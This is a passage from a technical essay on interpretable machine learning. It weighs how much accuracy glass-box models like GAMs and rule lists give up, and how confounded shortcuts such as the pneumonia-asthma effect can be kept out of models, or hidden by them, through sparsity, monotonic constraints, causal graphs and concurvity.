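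Rudin partly agrees, saying that there can be no all-purpose definition of interpretability and that people have to define it separately for each field. But the vagueness matters less for a short rule list or a GAM, because a person either can or can't follow the whole calculation. Krishnan's advice to pursue the goal directly also fits much of the evidence on shortcuts. For example, Zech's team changed the disease rates and looked at the images, and the researchers in the heart attack study sorted their features before training.

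Direct methods work best when people already suspect something, though. The Pittsburgh researchers had no plan to test asthma until they saw it in a readable rule. Of the cases so far, theirs is the best answer to Krishnan. It supports having a readable model during development, but it doesn't show that the same model has to make the decisions.

### How much accuracy does a glass box cost?

Rudin made her claim about accuracy before some of today's strongest competitors existed. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a continuously updated benchmark of 51 real datasets, chosen by hand from 1,053. It ranks models by Elo, the rating system used in chess. A random forest with default settings scores 1,000, and a model rated 400 points above another should win 91% of their comparisons.

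The table gives some of the ratings that *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists in a report dated 31 October 2026. The last column follows from the Elo formula. The top model is a tabular foundation model, a network trained in advance on a huge number of tables so that it can make predictions for a new table from labelled examples without further training. The other four are versions tuned and then combined across several settings for the benchmark.

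| Model | Can a person read it? | Elo | Expected wins against the EBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | No | 1,957 | 98% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | No | 1,411 | 71% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | No | 1,400 | 70% |
| EBM | Yes, before combining | 1,254 | – |
| Linear or logistic regression | Yes, before combining | 988 | 18% |

With default settings, the EBM is about level with LightGBM, at 1,192 against 1,184, so someone who doesn't change those settings may lose nothing by choosing the glass box over LightGBM. Tuning and combining adds 227 points to LightGBM's rating but only 63 to the EBM's. CatBoost is well ahead of the EBM even with default settings, at 1,361, and its lead grows to 371 points on the 13 datasets where the task is to predict a number.

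Elo ratings reflect how often a model wins but not by how much, so a small but consistent advantage can look large. Cheng and colleagues also list how far each model's error could fall if it matched the best model on each dataset. The average is 20.6% for the EBM, 16.7% for CatBoost and 4.4% for Kumo-Tabular. That puts CatBoost's error very roughly 5% below the EBM's, and Kumo-Tabular's about 17% below. If the EBM had an AUC of 0.850, CatBoost's would be about 0.857 and Kumo-Tabular's about 0.875. Many hospitals might accept the gap with CatBoost in return for a model they can read, but the gap with Kumo-Tabular is harder to dismiss.

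Another comparison, *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026), is more favorable to glass boxes. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) cites this study of GAMs as strong evidence against a trade-off. Its own experiments cover 216 datasets and 16 interpretable methods but no black boxes, so they don't test for one. In those experiments, EBMs were among the best methods at predicting numbers, while no method was reliably best at sorting cases into classes.

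The choice of glass box can greatly affect accuracy. *XNNTab* (2025) reports scores on seven datasets, using a measure of classification accuracy on which 1 is perfect. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.701 and XGBoost 0.716. On another, logistic regression scored only 0.358, while a decision tree scored 0.932 and XGBoost 0.974. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out that GAMs lose accuracy when the outcome depends on many features acting together.

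On some datasets, glass boxes are no less accurate than black boxes, which supports the modest version of Rudin's premise, that a glass box doesn't have to be less accurate. But the best models in 2026 appear to contradict the broader claim Rudin and colleagues made in 2021, that most algorithms perform similarly on tables and that even logistic regression is often hard to beat. This also weakens the proposed rule. If "the same level of performance" allows no margin, a company with a good foundation model could often show that no glass box matches it.

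Rudin could answer that a benchmark with fixed data leaves out the main advantage of a readable model, which is that people can use what they learn from it to improve the data. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that they left out feature engineering, or building better features, and that it could change the ranking. But the New York project is one team's experience, not a controlled comparison. A team could also use a glass box to clean up its data and then train a black box on the result.

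A better reason for caution is that TabArena draws its training and test cases at random from the same data, so a model can score better by learning any pattern that holds across the whole dataset, including one like the asthma effect. The black boxes' lead may come partly from real relationships that a GAM is too simple to represent and partly from shortcuts that it is too simple to learn, but we can't tell from the ratings how much each contributes.

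## Can the form of a model keep a shortcut out?

A model can be too simple to learn a particular shortcut. In the stars-and-moons pictures, for example, the stars were at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. A GAM trained on the position of each shape would add one curve $f$ for horizontal position to another curve $g$ for vertical position. To use the shortcut, the model would need $f(\text{right}) + g(\text{top})$ and $f(\text{left}) + g(\text{bottom})$ to be high for the stars, and $f(\text{left}) + g(\text{top})$ and $f(\text{right}) + g(\text{bottom})$ to be low for the moons. But the two sums for stars have the same total as the two sums for moons, so no pair of curves can do this, however much data the model gets.

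This kind of protection is accidental. Adding a single pairwise term could let the model use the shortcut, and banning pairwise terms would also exclude real effects. In the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, for example, one pairwise term showed risk falling with age among cancer patients and rising with age among everyone else. Many shortcuts also need only one feature. Asthma is a single yes/no column, so almost any model can use it.

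### Why a well-fitted model learns the pattern

Training a risk model usually means minimising log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to what actually happened. Suppose patients with features $x$ die with probability $p$ and the model predicts $q$. The expected loss for such a patient is

$$L(q) = -p \ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q).$$

The derivative of the expected log loss, $-p/q + (1-p)/(1-q)$, is zero only at $q = p$. The best possible prediction is therefore $P(y \mid x)$, the death rate among patients with those features, whatever produced that rate. *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning* (2016) states more generally that the best decision rule depends only on $P(y \mid x)$ and stays the best even if the mix of patients changes.

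Adding a feature can't make the best achievable loss worse. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) sets out a standard theorem that a new feature lowers that loss whenever it carries information about the outcome that the other features lack. Asthma carried such information in the earlier invented example, where a tenth of the patients had asthma. Of these, 6% died when treated in intensive care, compared with 11% of the other patients, who received ordinary care. Three models, which differ only in their prediction for asthma, score as follows on those records.

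| What the model does with asthma | Predicted risk for asthmatics | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Learns the recorded pattern | 6% | 0.3346 |
| Ignores asthma | 10.5% | 0.3359 |
| Predicts the risk in ordinary care | 30% | 0.3526 |

For a hospital deciding who needs intensive care, this ranking is backwards. The gap between the top two rows is small for each patient, but over 10,000 patients it adds up to 13.7, which makes the records about 900,000 times as likely under the model that uses asthma. With that much data, any type of model that can represent the pattern will learn it unless something in the training stops it.

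This derivation describes the best predictor, which actual training may not reach. A model trained on very few asthmatics might miss the pattern. Training can also produce a shortcut that the best predictor doesn't need. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) studies tasks in which one feature determines the answer perfectly, as shape does for stars and moons, and finds that models trained in the ordinary way on log loss still rely on less predictive shortcuts. The derivation therefore gives a reason to expect confounded effects in well-fitted models, but models can also learn shortcuts on tasks without such effects.

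### Two worlds with the same records

Better fit doesn't help, because it doesn't favour models that describe the world correctly. Two different worlds could produce the same data. Suppose that in both, every asthmatic with pneumonia gets intensive care and nobody else does. In one, asthma protects people, perhaps because asthmatics notice breathing problems early, and intensive care adds nothing. In the other, asthma is dangerous, but intensive care saves most of the asthmatics.

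| Deaths per 1,000 patients | World where asthma protects | World where asthma harms |
|---|---|---|
| Asthmatics in intensive care | 60 | 60 |
| Asthmatics in ordinary care | 60 | 300 |
| Other patients in ordinary care | 110 | 110 |

The situation in the middle row never occurs in either world, so the hospital has no records of it. The records are therefore the same in both worlds, and so is everything calculated from them, including the log loss, the AUC on held-out patients and every curve of a GAM. But if the hospital stops giving asthmatics intensive care, the number of asthmatics who die stays the same in one world and rises by 240 per 1,000 in the other.

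The problem extends beyond this example. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) shows that, without further assumptions, the distribution of observed data never determines the results of every possible intervention. According to *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that observational data leave the effects of interventions undetermined for almost all causal models. These theorems concern the data, so they apply equally to a rule list and a neural network.

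### Recording the treatment

An obvious response is to add a column for intensive care. In these two worlds that doesn't help, because the new column is an exact copy of the asthma column. A logistic regression would have the form

$$\text{log-odds of death} = -2.09 + a \cdot \text{asthma} + c \cdot \text{intensive care},$$

and since the two features always occur together, the records determine only the sum $a + c = -0.66$. In the world where asthma protects, the right values are $a = -0.66$ and $c = 0$. In the world where it harms, they are $a = +1.24$ and $c = -1.90$. Both versions predict 6% for every asthmatic in the records. An EBM would split the effect and give each column about −0.33. Someone reading the model would see two mildly protective terms, which is wrong in both worlds.

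Statisticians call this a lack of overlap, meaning that the data contain no similar patients who received different treatments. Even a little overlap would make the two worlds much easier to tell apart. If 50 of the 1,000 asthmatics had received ordinary care, about three of them would have died in one world and 15 in the other. But that comparison is fair only if the doctors didn't choose those 50 because they were less ill.

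Lack of overlap is a problem in published models. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of 58 studies that modelled how patients fare on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart or lungs. All 58 included only patients who received ECMO, although 11 had the stated main aim of helping doctors decide whether to start it. The data behind these models contain nothing about what happens to patients without the machine, however readable the models are.

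Even with plenty of overlap, a recorded treatment can mislead. PREDICT, a cardiovascular model based on more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, includes a term for drugs that lower blood pressure. For one example patient, a woman who smokes, it gives a five-year risk of 11% with the drugs and 8% without them. Van Geloven and colleagues think this is most likely because doctors had prescribed the drugs to people with a history of high blood pressure, which the model leaves out. Training only on people who weren't taking the drugs wouldn't solve the problem either, because it would give about the same 8%.

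Adding more columns can make the problem worse. In an English study of more than 17 million adults, a model with many risk factors linked current smoking to a lower risk of dying from covid-19. A likely explanation is that the model also included respiratory diseases, which smoking causes, so the terms for those diseases accounted for part of smoking's harm. The researchers had warned against reading the model causally, but van Geloven and colleagues report that policymakers read it that way anyway, and that France nearly left smokers out of its measures to protect vulnerable people.

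### Sparsity

Restricting the form of a model might still exclude a shortcut, even though the data can't identify it. The most common restriction in glass-box models is sparsity, which limits the number of terms or rules. The rule-list algorithm CORELS adds a penalty $\lambda$ per rule to the training error, and Angelino and colleagues prove that every rule in an optimal list must therefore classify at least a fraction $\lambda$ of the training cases correctly. At $\lambda = 0.01$, an optimal list can't include a separate rule for a pattern that affects fewer than 1% of patients, whether that pattern is a shortcut or a real danger.

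For more common shortcuts, the result depends on how many errors the rule prevents. In an invented example, two hospitals each have 10,000 pneumonia patients. At each hospital, 1,000 patients are severely ill and 600 of those die, while 500 of the other 9,000 die. The severely ill patients include 100 asthmatics at one hospital and 200 at the other, and intensive care saves 90% of these asthmatics at both. The algorithm can use two conditions, "severely ill" and "asthma", and each rule carries a penalty of 0.01.

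| Rule list | Score with 100 severely ill asthmatics | Score with 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Predict survival for everyone | 0.110 | 0.110 |
| Severely ill: predict death | **0.100** | **0.100** |
| Asthma: predict survival; otherwise, severely ill: predict death | 0.102 | **0.094** |

The algorithm favors lower scores, so it keeps the asthma rule only if the rule prevents more errors than its penalty, which is equivalent to 100 errors. At the hospital where severely ill asthmatics are rarer, the rule prevents 80 errors, so the algorithm drops it. At the other hospital, it prevents 160 and stays. Sparsity has removed only the weaker version of the shortcut, even though an asthmatic without intensive care would be in the same danger at either hospital.

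Raising the penalty per rule to 0.018 would remove the asthma rule from the second hospital's list and keep the severity rule, but the only apparent reason to choose that penalty is distrust of the asthma rule. The protection at the first hospital is fragile too, because CORELS penalizes each rule equally, however many conditions it contains. The Broward County list, for example, includes rules with two conditions. If "severely ill without asthma" were an available condition, a single rule predicting death for those patients would score 0.092 at the first hospital, much better than the alternatives, and the shorter list would contain the shortcut.

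The way CORELS counts errors also matters. A rule that identifies a fall in risk from 11% to 6% prevents no errors, because the list predicts survival in either case. A rule list fitted this way would therefore miss the asthma pattern in the simpler example, while a logistic regression, which is also readable, would learn it. But such a list also can't distinguish a patient with a 1% risk from one with a 40% risk, which the Pittsburgh group needed to do.

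### Monotonic constraints

A monotonic constraint lets the predicted risk move in only one direction as a feature increases. *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints* (2020) notes that people have long used such constraints to build prior knowledge into models, including GAMs. They seem like the natural fix for an asthma term with the wrong sign.

In *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026) tested models on data from 435 patients in a British trial for early bladder cancer. The cancer returned in 45.1% of patients with the least advanced stage, 28.4% of those at the next stage and 18.8% of those with carcinoma in situ, an aggressive flat tumour. This is the reverse of the order in medical guidelines. The researchers think patients with worse disease probably received stronger treatment, but they couldn't test this because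 the trial had no measure of treatment that was independent enough of severity.

The researchers then changed each patient's record to make the disease one step worse, left everything else the same, and checked whether the predicted risk fell. In XGBoost, a black box, it fell in 90.2% of the tests for carcinoma in situ and 74.3% of those for tumour stage. As in other cases, the readable model, here logistic regression, learned the same wrong pattern as the black box. It gave carcinoma in situ a negative weight in all 50 rounds of training and tumour stage a negative weight in 41.

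Abbas and colleagues next retrained XGBoost with constraints on seven features, so that worse values could never lower the predicted risk. This necessarily removed the wrong directions, and the AUC was 0.723, against 0.718 without the constraints. But stage fell to 17th of 18 features in importance, and carcinoma in situ fell to last. The constraint "silences" these features, in the paper's word, rather than teaching the model that advanced cancer is more dangerous.

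In the asthma example, the best weight without a constraint is −0.66, and the loss rises steadily as the weight moves up from there. If the weight can't be negative, the best value is therefore zero. The constrained model then predicts a 10.5% risk for asthmatics, the same as a model without asthma as an input, although their risk in ordinary care is 30%. Abbas and colleagues argue that a model with no effect of stage is safer than one with a reversed effect. That seems right, but such a model still treats a dangerous condition as irrelevant.

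The constraint also works only if someone knows the right direction. If asthma really does protect patients, forbidding a negative weight would discard a true effect, and nobody can tell from the records whether it does. Abbas and colleagues took their directions from European risk tables and guidelines. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, asked five clinicians. Their data covered 85,432 people treated for prostate cancer, and they constrained nine features, including age and tumour stage, after most of the clinicians agreed on a direction and a senior colleague had discussed the list with them. XGBoost predicted ten-year survival with an AUC of 0.77 with or without the constraints. The constrained models did better with only 100 or 200 training patients, but with more data the two kinds performed similarly and still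 made different predictions. The researchers therefore couldn't choose between them on accuracy, and the choice depended on what the clinicians believed.

GAMs offer another way to apply a constraint. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) describes a method for searching the Rashomon set for a model whose curve for a chosen feature only rises. Suppose the search accepts any model whose loss is within 1% of the best. In the asthma example, it could remove the dangerous term by finding a model that ignores asthma, whose loss is only 0.4% worse than the best. It couldn't find the model the hospital needs, which predicts 30% for asthmatics, because that model's loss is 5.4% worse.

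### Deleting the feature

A constraint that only removes asthma's effect on the prediction does no more than deleting the asthma column before training. In the invented example, every patient would then get a prediction of 10.5%, which is above the 8% cutoff for intensive care. The asthmatics would be safe, but only because the model would send everyone to intensive care.

Real tables have other columns. Suppose this one records inhaler prescriptions, which 90% of asthmatics and 1% of other patients have, and suppose that an inhaler has no bearing on death beyond its link with asthma. Among patients with inhalers, the recorded death rate is

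$$\frac{900 \times 0.06 + 90 \times 0.11}{990} \approx 6.5\%.$$

A model trained without the asthma column would still learn the shortcut from inhaler use, and the hospital would deny inhaler users intensive care. Of every 1,000 asthmatics, 276 would die, compared with 300 if the column had stayed and 60 under the old policy. Deleting the column would prevent few of these deaths because inhaler use is such a good proxy for asthma.

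The actual pneumonia table had no inhaler column, but it included wheezing and chronic lung disease. Caruana and colleagues mention removing the asthma feature as one possible fix for the neural networks but don't report trying it, so it is unknown how far the other columns would have replaced asthma. In the heart attack study, proxies did preserve part of the gap between the sexes.

Proxies can get around a constraint in the same way. Abbas and colleagues had to remove several composite scores from their data because the scores partly encoded the tumour's stage or the presence of carcinoma in situ. They could do this because they knew how the scores were built, but a proxy that arises by chance or from local habits has no definition to consult.

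### Models built on a causal graph

A more ambitious restriction starts from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Zapata Gonzalez (2026), in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, tested this on a simulated factory. Each record gives a production batch's size, material, number of workers ("personnel"), productivity index and energy use. Energy use depends on batch size and productivity. Personnel has no effect on it, but bigger batches need more workers, so personnel and energy use rise together.

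He trained six types of model on 8,000 batches. The ordinary versions could use every column to predict energy. The graph-based versions predicted each variable only from its direct causes, so their model of energy did not use personnel as an input. He tested both versions on 8,000 new batches, then used them to estimate how much energy the factory would use if every batch had a size of 300. The table gives the total error as a percentage of total energy use.

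| Model | Can a person read it? | New batches: ordinary | New batches: with graph | Size set to 300: ordinary | Size set to 300: with graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAM | Yes | 0.22% | 0.15% | 10.2% | 0.41% |
| Symbolic regression | Yes | 0.75% | 0.14% | 42.4% | 0.34% |
| Linear regression | Yes | 0.74% | 9.50% | 41.5% | 6.19% |
| Random forest | No | 7.81% | 7.64% | 8.7% | 0.68% |
| XGBoost | No | 3.43% | 3.55% | 11.5% | 0.74% |
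| Neural network | No | 2.01% | 12.64% | 42.3% | 0.60% |

The ordinary GAM was the most accurate of the ordinary models on new batches, but its error grew more than fortyfold when the batch size changed. Like the others that Zapata Gonzalez examined, it relied heavily on personnel. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, found a simple equation containing only productivity and personnel. The equation was easy to read, but it left out batch size and had the largest error of all on the question about batch size.

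Every model with the graph answered that question better than the best ordinary model. XGBoost with the graph had an error of 0.74%, compared with 10.2% for the ordinary GAM, so the graph mattered much more than readability. Some of the gain may not come from ignoring personnel, because when the size changed, the graph-based models also updated the columns that depend on it, while the ordinary models kept every other column at its old value.

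The graph was perfect because Zapata Gonzalez read it off the equations he had used to generate the data. He says that he didn't test what happens when the graph is wrong, and that nobody can confirm in practice that a graph is exactly right. A manager of a real factory would have to know that extra workers don't use extra energy, and in some factories they would. The experiment is good evidence that correct causal knowledge can keep a shortcut out of a model, but it doesn't show how often people have such knowledge.

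His second experiment was less encouraging. It used four artificial benchmark datasets, again with the correct graphs. On questions about interventions, the graphs cut the GAM's error from 112% to 105%. Always predicting zero would give an error of 100% on this measure, so the GAM's answers weren't useful even with the correct graphs.

A graph would not settle the asthma question either. A graph with arrows from asthma to intensive care, from asthma to death, and from intensive care to death fits both imagined worlds. It correctly shows that treatment lies between asthma and death, but the sizes of the effects remain unknown as long as every asthmatic gets the same care.

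Keeping only the causes can also make ordinary forecasts worse. *Predictors from causal features do not generalize better to new domains* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) compared models on 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. Models that used every available feature were always more accurate than those restricted to causes, even in places or groups they hadn't been trained on. Algorithms that look for causes in the data automatically either failed to run or chose features that worked no better than the causes the researchers had picked themselves. The study tested forecasts in new settings, not the effects of decisions, so it doesn't contradict the factory result. A manager who only wants to forecast next month's energy bill may be better off keeping personnel in the model.

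### The best case for prevention

People can use constraints and graphs to keep a shortcut out of a model if they know enough about it beforehand. The best argument that glass-box models help prevent shortcuts is that they make such knowledge easy to apply. In a GAM without pairwise terms, asthma affects the prediction only through its own curve, so a limit on that curve controls everything the model does with the asthma column. A doctor who has never trained a model can look at the plot and say which way the curve should slope.

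This convenience is useful, but it isn't exclusive to interpretable models. Abbas's and Vallon's teams both put their constraints into XGBoost, where they hold for every patient even though nobody can read the whole model. Pairwise terms can also make a GAM's plots misleading. *Monotone Tree-Based GAMI Models by Adapting XGBoost* (2023) notes that when features are correlated, the curve shown for a feature may dip even if the model's predictions only rise with that feature. A doctor checking the plots could then object to a model that already does what the doctor wants.

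The readable form has a clearer advantage when people know about some features but haven't thought about others. Abbas and colleagues had an expected direction for seven of their 18 features, and their test could find errors only in those seven. A GAM would also have displayed curves for the other eleven, and someone might have added a constraint before training the final model, but only if they recognised that a curve was wrong.

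## When does a glass-box model hide or misstate what it has learned?

A glass-box model with a curve for every feature makes its predictions by adding up the curves, so the curves describe the calculation exactly. But many sets of curves add up to almost the same predictions, and a reader sees only the set that one fitting method produced. A curve is also easy to misread, because it shows what a feature adds when the model already has all the others.

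### Equally accurate models that disagree about race

*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) compared nine ways of fitting a GAM on ten datasets. The datasets ranged in size from 457 heart patients to 284,807 credit card transactions, and included the 14,199 pneumonia records from Pittsburgh. The table shows five of the nine methods.

| Method | How it builds its curves | Average AUC, ten datasets | AUC, COMPAS data |
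|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | Small trees, taking the features in turn | 0.866 | 0.743 |
| XGBoost with one split per tree | Small trees, most useful feature first | 0.866 | 0.745 |
| Splines | Smooth curves | 0.865 | 0.743 |
| FLAM | Flat steps, with a penalty for every jump | 0.864 | 0.742 |
| Sparse EBM | As the EBM, but most useful feature first | 0.862 | 0.745 |

The averages for the first four methods are within 0.002 of each other, and a black box, XGBoost with deeper trees, also scored 0.866. Someone choosing by accuracy would have little reason to prefer one over another.

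The COMPAS data describe 6,172 people from Broward County using six features, including race. Race had a strong effect on the predicted risk of reoffending in the spline model but almost none in the sparse EBM. In the spline model, predicted risk also rose steeply with time in jail, while FLAM's curve for that feature was flat.

Each race curve here shows exactly how its model uses the race column, unlike ProPublica's race effect, which came from an approximation of COMPAS. Even so, the models give opposite impressions of whether race matters in these records.

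At each step, the sparse EBM's algorithm improves the curve of whichever feature reduces the error most. If age and criminal history carry some of the same information as race, their curves can capture it first, leaving the race curve flat. The model's predictions may then still differ by race. Chang and colleagues warn that a sparse model can hide bias in this way and recommend models that spread their effects over many features, such as the ordinary EBM.

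But a flat curve can also mean that the model has learned less about race. If the other curves had absorbed the whole effect, the predictions and the log loss would have stayed the same. But the sparse EBM's loss was 0.5% higher than the ordinary EBM's overall and 6.5% higher for Asian defendants, of whom there were only 31. Their average loss rose from 0.470 to 0.500, or by about 0.9 in total. A single person could account for that rise if the model had cut the probability it gave to their actual outcome from 50% to 20%. For the 11 Native American defendants, the loss fell by 2.3%.

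In census data on the incomes of 32,561 people, where the groups are larger, the sparse EBM's loss was 5.3% higher than the ordinary EBM's overall and 19% higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "other". This looks like strong evidence that sparsity harms small groups. When Chang and colleagues removed race from the ordinary EBM, the loss for those 271 people rose by only 1%, so most of the harm must have come from how the sparse model handled the other features rather than from the race curve.

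### Jumps that smooth curves miss and trees invent

The type of curve matters too. Chang and colleagues fitted GAMs to 24,508 intensive-care records to predict death. One feature measured how well a patient's lungs passed oxygen into the blood. Staff usually didn't take this measurement in healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data filled the gaps with the average, 332. The records therefore contained a large group of fairly healthy people with a reading of exactly 332.

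The EBM and FLAM curves both dropped sharply at that value, and a reader who noticed the drop could have worked out what had happened. The spline model's curve couldn't bend sharply enough to follow the drop, so it was distorted across the whole range from 300 to 600, and the model underestimated the risk for patients who really had those readings.

The drop in predicted risk at 332 becomes a shortcut if the hospital starts measuring everyone, because a sick patient with a true reading of 332 would then get the low risk of people who were too well to need the test. The spline model also learned this shortcut, but its smooth curve blurred the drop and made it harder to see.

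The curves for systolic blood pressure also differed. Risk rose with pressure, but the tree-based models showed dips near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues think these are thresholds at which doctors treat patients more aggressively. If so, the dips have the same cause as the asthma effect, and it would be dangerous to conclude that a patient at 201 needs less care than one at 199. Neither splines nor FLAM showed the dips, although FLAM and the EBM had the same AUC on these records, 0.834.

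Tree-based models also produce false alarms, which weakens the case for choosing them to expose shortcuts. In a second experiment, the researchers kept the patients' real features and replaced the deaths with outcomes generated from a known GAM. When the true blood-pressure curve was smooth, the tree-based models still learned a jump at 225 and a drop at 175.

Chang and colleagues conclude that a method's built-in tendencies can outweigh the true pattern. This result weakens their explanation of the real dips, because two of the three occur in the same places as the false ones. Treatment thresholds remain a plausible explanation, but confirming it would require records of who received which treatment. An automatic search for jumps at round numbers would have the same problem.

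Each method generally recovered the true curves best when they were the kind it draws. Chang and colleagues scored each method by its worst result across different kinds of true curves, from 0 (the least faithful method) to 100 (the most faithful). On the pneumonia data, FLAM scored 64, single-split XGBoost 60, the EBM 40 and splines 4. They recommend tree-based GAMs after weighing six criteria, including accuracy and the ability to reveal anomalies. (Caruana, who helped develop the EBM, is a co-author.) On faithfulness, though, the EBM scored well below FLAM, which had missed the blood-pressure dips.

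### One shortcut, six small curves

Spreading effects over many features has a cost for anyone looking for a shortcut. In the invented pneumonia example, asthma lowered the log-odds of death by 0.66. Suppose the hospital's table contains six columns that are nearly identical: an asthma diagnosis, an inhaler prescription, a visit to an asthma clinic and three more like them. An EBM would divide the effect about equally:

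$$-0.66 \approx 6 \times (-0.11).$$

Each column alone would appear to lower an 11% risk to about 10%. A patient with a "yes" in all six would still get a prediction of 6%, so the shortcut is as strong as before. But a reader now has to notice six weak effects and add them up. For comparison, the age curve in the real pneumonia model covers a range of 0.62.

Ranking the features by importance makes this worse. A common importance score is a curve's average distance from its own mean. With one asthmatic in ten patients, a single asthma column would score about 0.12, but each of the six columns would score only 0.02. In a model with dozens of features, all six could rank near the bottom.

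A sparse method would probably put the whole −0.66 on one column, which would make this effect visible even though the sparse fit may have hidden the race effect. But it would choose the column more or less arbitrarily, and a reader might react differently to "asthma" than to "attended clinic".

Statisticians use the word "concurvity" for the general problem, in which some curve of one feature nearly equals a combination of curves of other features. With two features, suppose that $h(x_1) \approx k(x_2)$ for every patient in the records. Then for any number $\Delta$,

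$$f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) \approx [f_1(x_1) + \Delta h(x_1)] + [f_2(x_2) - \Delta k(x_2)].$$

Someone could make $\Delta$ large and get two dramatic curves that cancel each other out, or choose $\Delta$ to flatten one curve, and the predictions would hardly change.

In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) simulated an outcome that depended directly on three features, $X_1$, $X_5$ and $X_6$, where $X_5$ was almost exactly the square of another feature, $X_3$. They then fitted GAMs whose curves were small neural networks. The average error was 0.528 with the three correct features and 0.539 with $X_3$ in place of $X_5$, a difference about as large as the variation between repeated runs of the same model (about 0.01). A reader of the second model would see a clear curve for $X_3$, which has no direct effect on the outcome, and would find little in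 the model's accuracy to suggest a problem.

Some researchers add a penalty that discourages correlated curves. Zhang and colleagues point out that if two columns are identical, the penalty makes the model use only one of them, and the data provide no basis for choosing which. They suggest showing experts several equally good models from the Rashomon set. This would have revealed the disagreement about race, but experts would have had many more plots to read.

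Another option is to measure the importance of a whole group of features. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups of Features* (Bosschieter et al., 2025) applied this to depressive symptoms and to recovery after hip replacements, and found that it gave a more accurate picture than looking at single features. For the six asthma columns, it would recover the full −0.66. But someone first has to group the six columns, which is easy if they have names like "inhaler" and hard if they are labeled with billing codes.

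### Pairwise terms

Pairwise terms add a further ambiguity, even when the features are unrelated. A heat map of two features can contain anything that a curve of one of them can, so part of an effect can move from the curve to the heat map without changing any prediction:

$$f_1(x_1) + f_{12}(x_1, x_2) = [f_1(x_1) - h(x_1)] + [f_{12}(x_1, x_2) + h(x_1)].$$

Suppose asthma lowers the log-odds by 0.66 for both men and women. A model could show this as an asthma curve of −0.66 and an empty heat map for asthma and sex. It could also show a flat asthma curve and a heat map with −0.66 for asthmatics of both sexes. Someone who checked only the second model's curves would conclude that it did not use asthma.

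Fitting methods are usually designed to avoid this. Fitting the single curves first, as Caruana and colleagues did, would put the whole effect into the asthma curve. Other methods require each row and column of a heat map to average zero. These conventions are sensible, but they affect what the curves look like.

Zhang and colleagues give a useful example:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2) - 0.1x_1 - 0.1x_2.$$

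Written this way, the curves for $x_1$ and $x_2$ both slope gently downwards. But if $x_1$ is the smaller of the two, raising it by 1 without overtaking $x_2$ raises the prediction by 0.9. If we instead move the average effect of $x_1$ from the pairwise term into the curve for $x_1$, and both features follow a standard normal distribution, that curve rises until $x_1$ is about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean, then falls. A doctor who expected the risk to rise with $x_1$ would object to the first plot and mostly accept the second, though both describe the same model.

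The averages also depend on who is in the data. Suppose asthma lowers the log-odds by 1 in patients over 65 and has no effect in younger ones. If two-thirds of a hospital's patients are over 65, the asthma curve shows an effect of −0.67 when the heat map averages zero. At a hospital where only a tenth are over 65, the same model's curve would show −0.10, and most of the effect for older patients would be in the heat map. A reader at the second hospital would have to check the heat map as well to find the shortcut.

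### What an unmeasured cause leaves visible

In the cases so far, the plots contained the information about the shortcut, even if it was hard to find. When a confounder is missing from the table, it has no plot, and a reader can see only its influence on the features that the table does contain.

In the pneumonia models, the missing treatment left a clue, since it gave asthma the wrong sign. That was partly luck. In the invented example, 30% of asthmatics would die in ordinary care, and 11% of other patients do. The asthma term then depends on how well intensive care works:

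| Asthmatics who die in intensive care | Fitted asthma term | Term the hospital needs | What a doctor would probably think |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | −0.66 | +1.24 | Asthma seems to protect people, which is odd |
| 11% | 0 | +1.24 | Asthma makes no difference |
| 20% | +0.70 | +1.24 | Asthma is dangerous, as expected |

All three models understate the danger of leaving asthmatics in ordinary care. In the second, the harm from asthma and the benefit of treatment cancel exactly, so the curve is flat and shows no effect to question. The third is in one way worse, because its curve matches what the doctor already believed but implies an odds ratio of about 2, when the correct one is about 3.5.

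People who look for confounded effects by checking for surprising curves will mostly find those that reverse a known effect, so the published examples are likely to be a biased sample. The asthma example became famous because the treatment was good enough to reverse the sign. Nobody knows how many terms in the same models have the right sign but the wrong size.

### Features that help without predicting anything

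A reader can also make the opposite mistake and suspect a suppressor variable that is doing its job of cancelling noise in another feature. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe about the simplest case possible. Let $x_2$ be independent of the outcome $y$, and let

$$x_1 = y - x_2.$$

Here $x_1$ is a measurement of $y$ that $x_2$ has contaminated. Adding the two features gives $x_1 + x_2 = y$, so a linear model that gives each a weight of 1 makes no errors. To check that no other weights do as well, call them $w_1$ and $w_2$. The model's error is

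$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 - y = (w_1 - 1)y + (w_2 - w_1)x_2.$$

If $y$ and $x_2$ have a mean of zero, their independence makes the average squared error

$$(w_1 - 1)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(y) + (w_2 - w_1)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_2),$$

which is zero only when both weights are 1. The best model therefore gives a feature that is unrelated to the outcome exactly the same weight as the feature that contains all the information.

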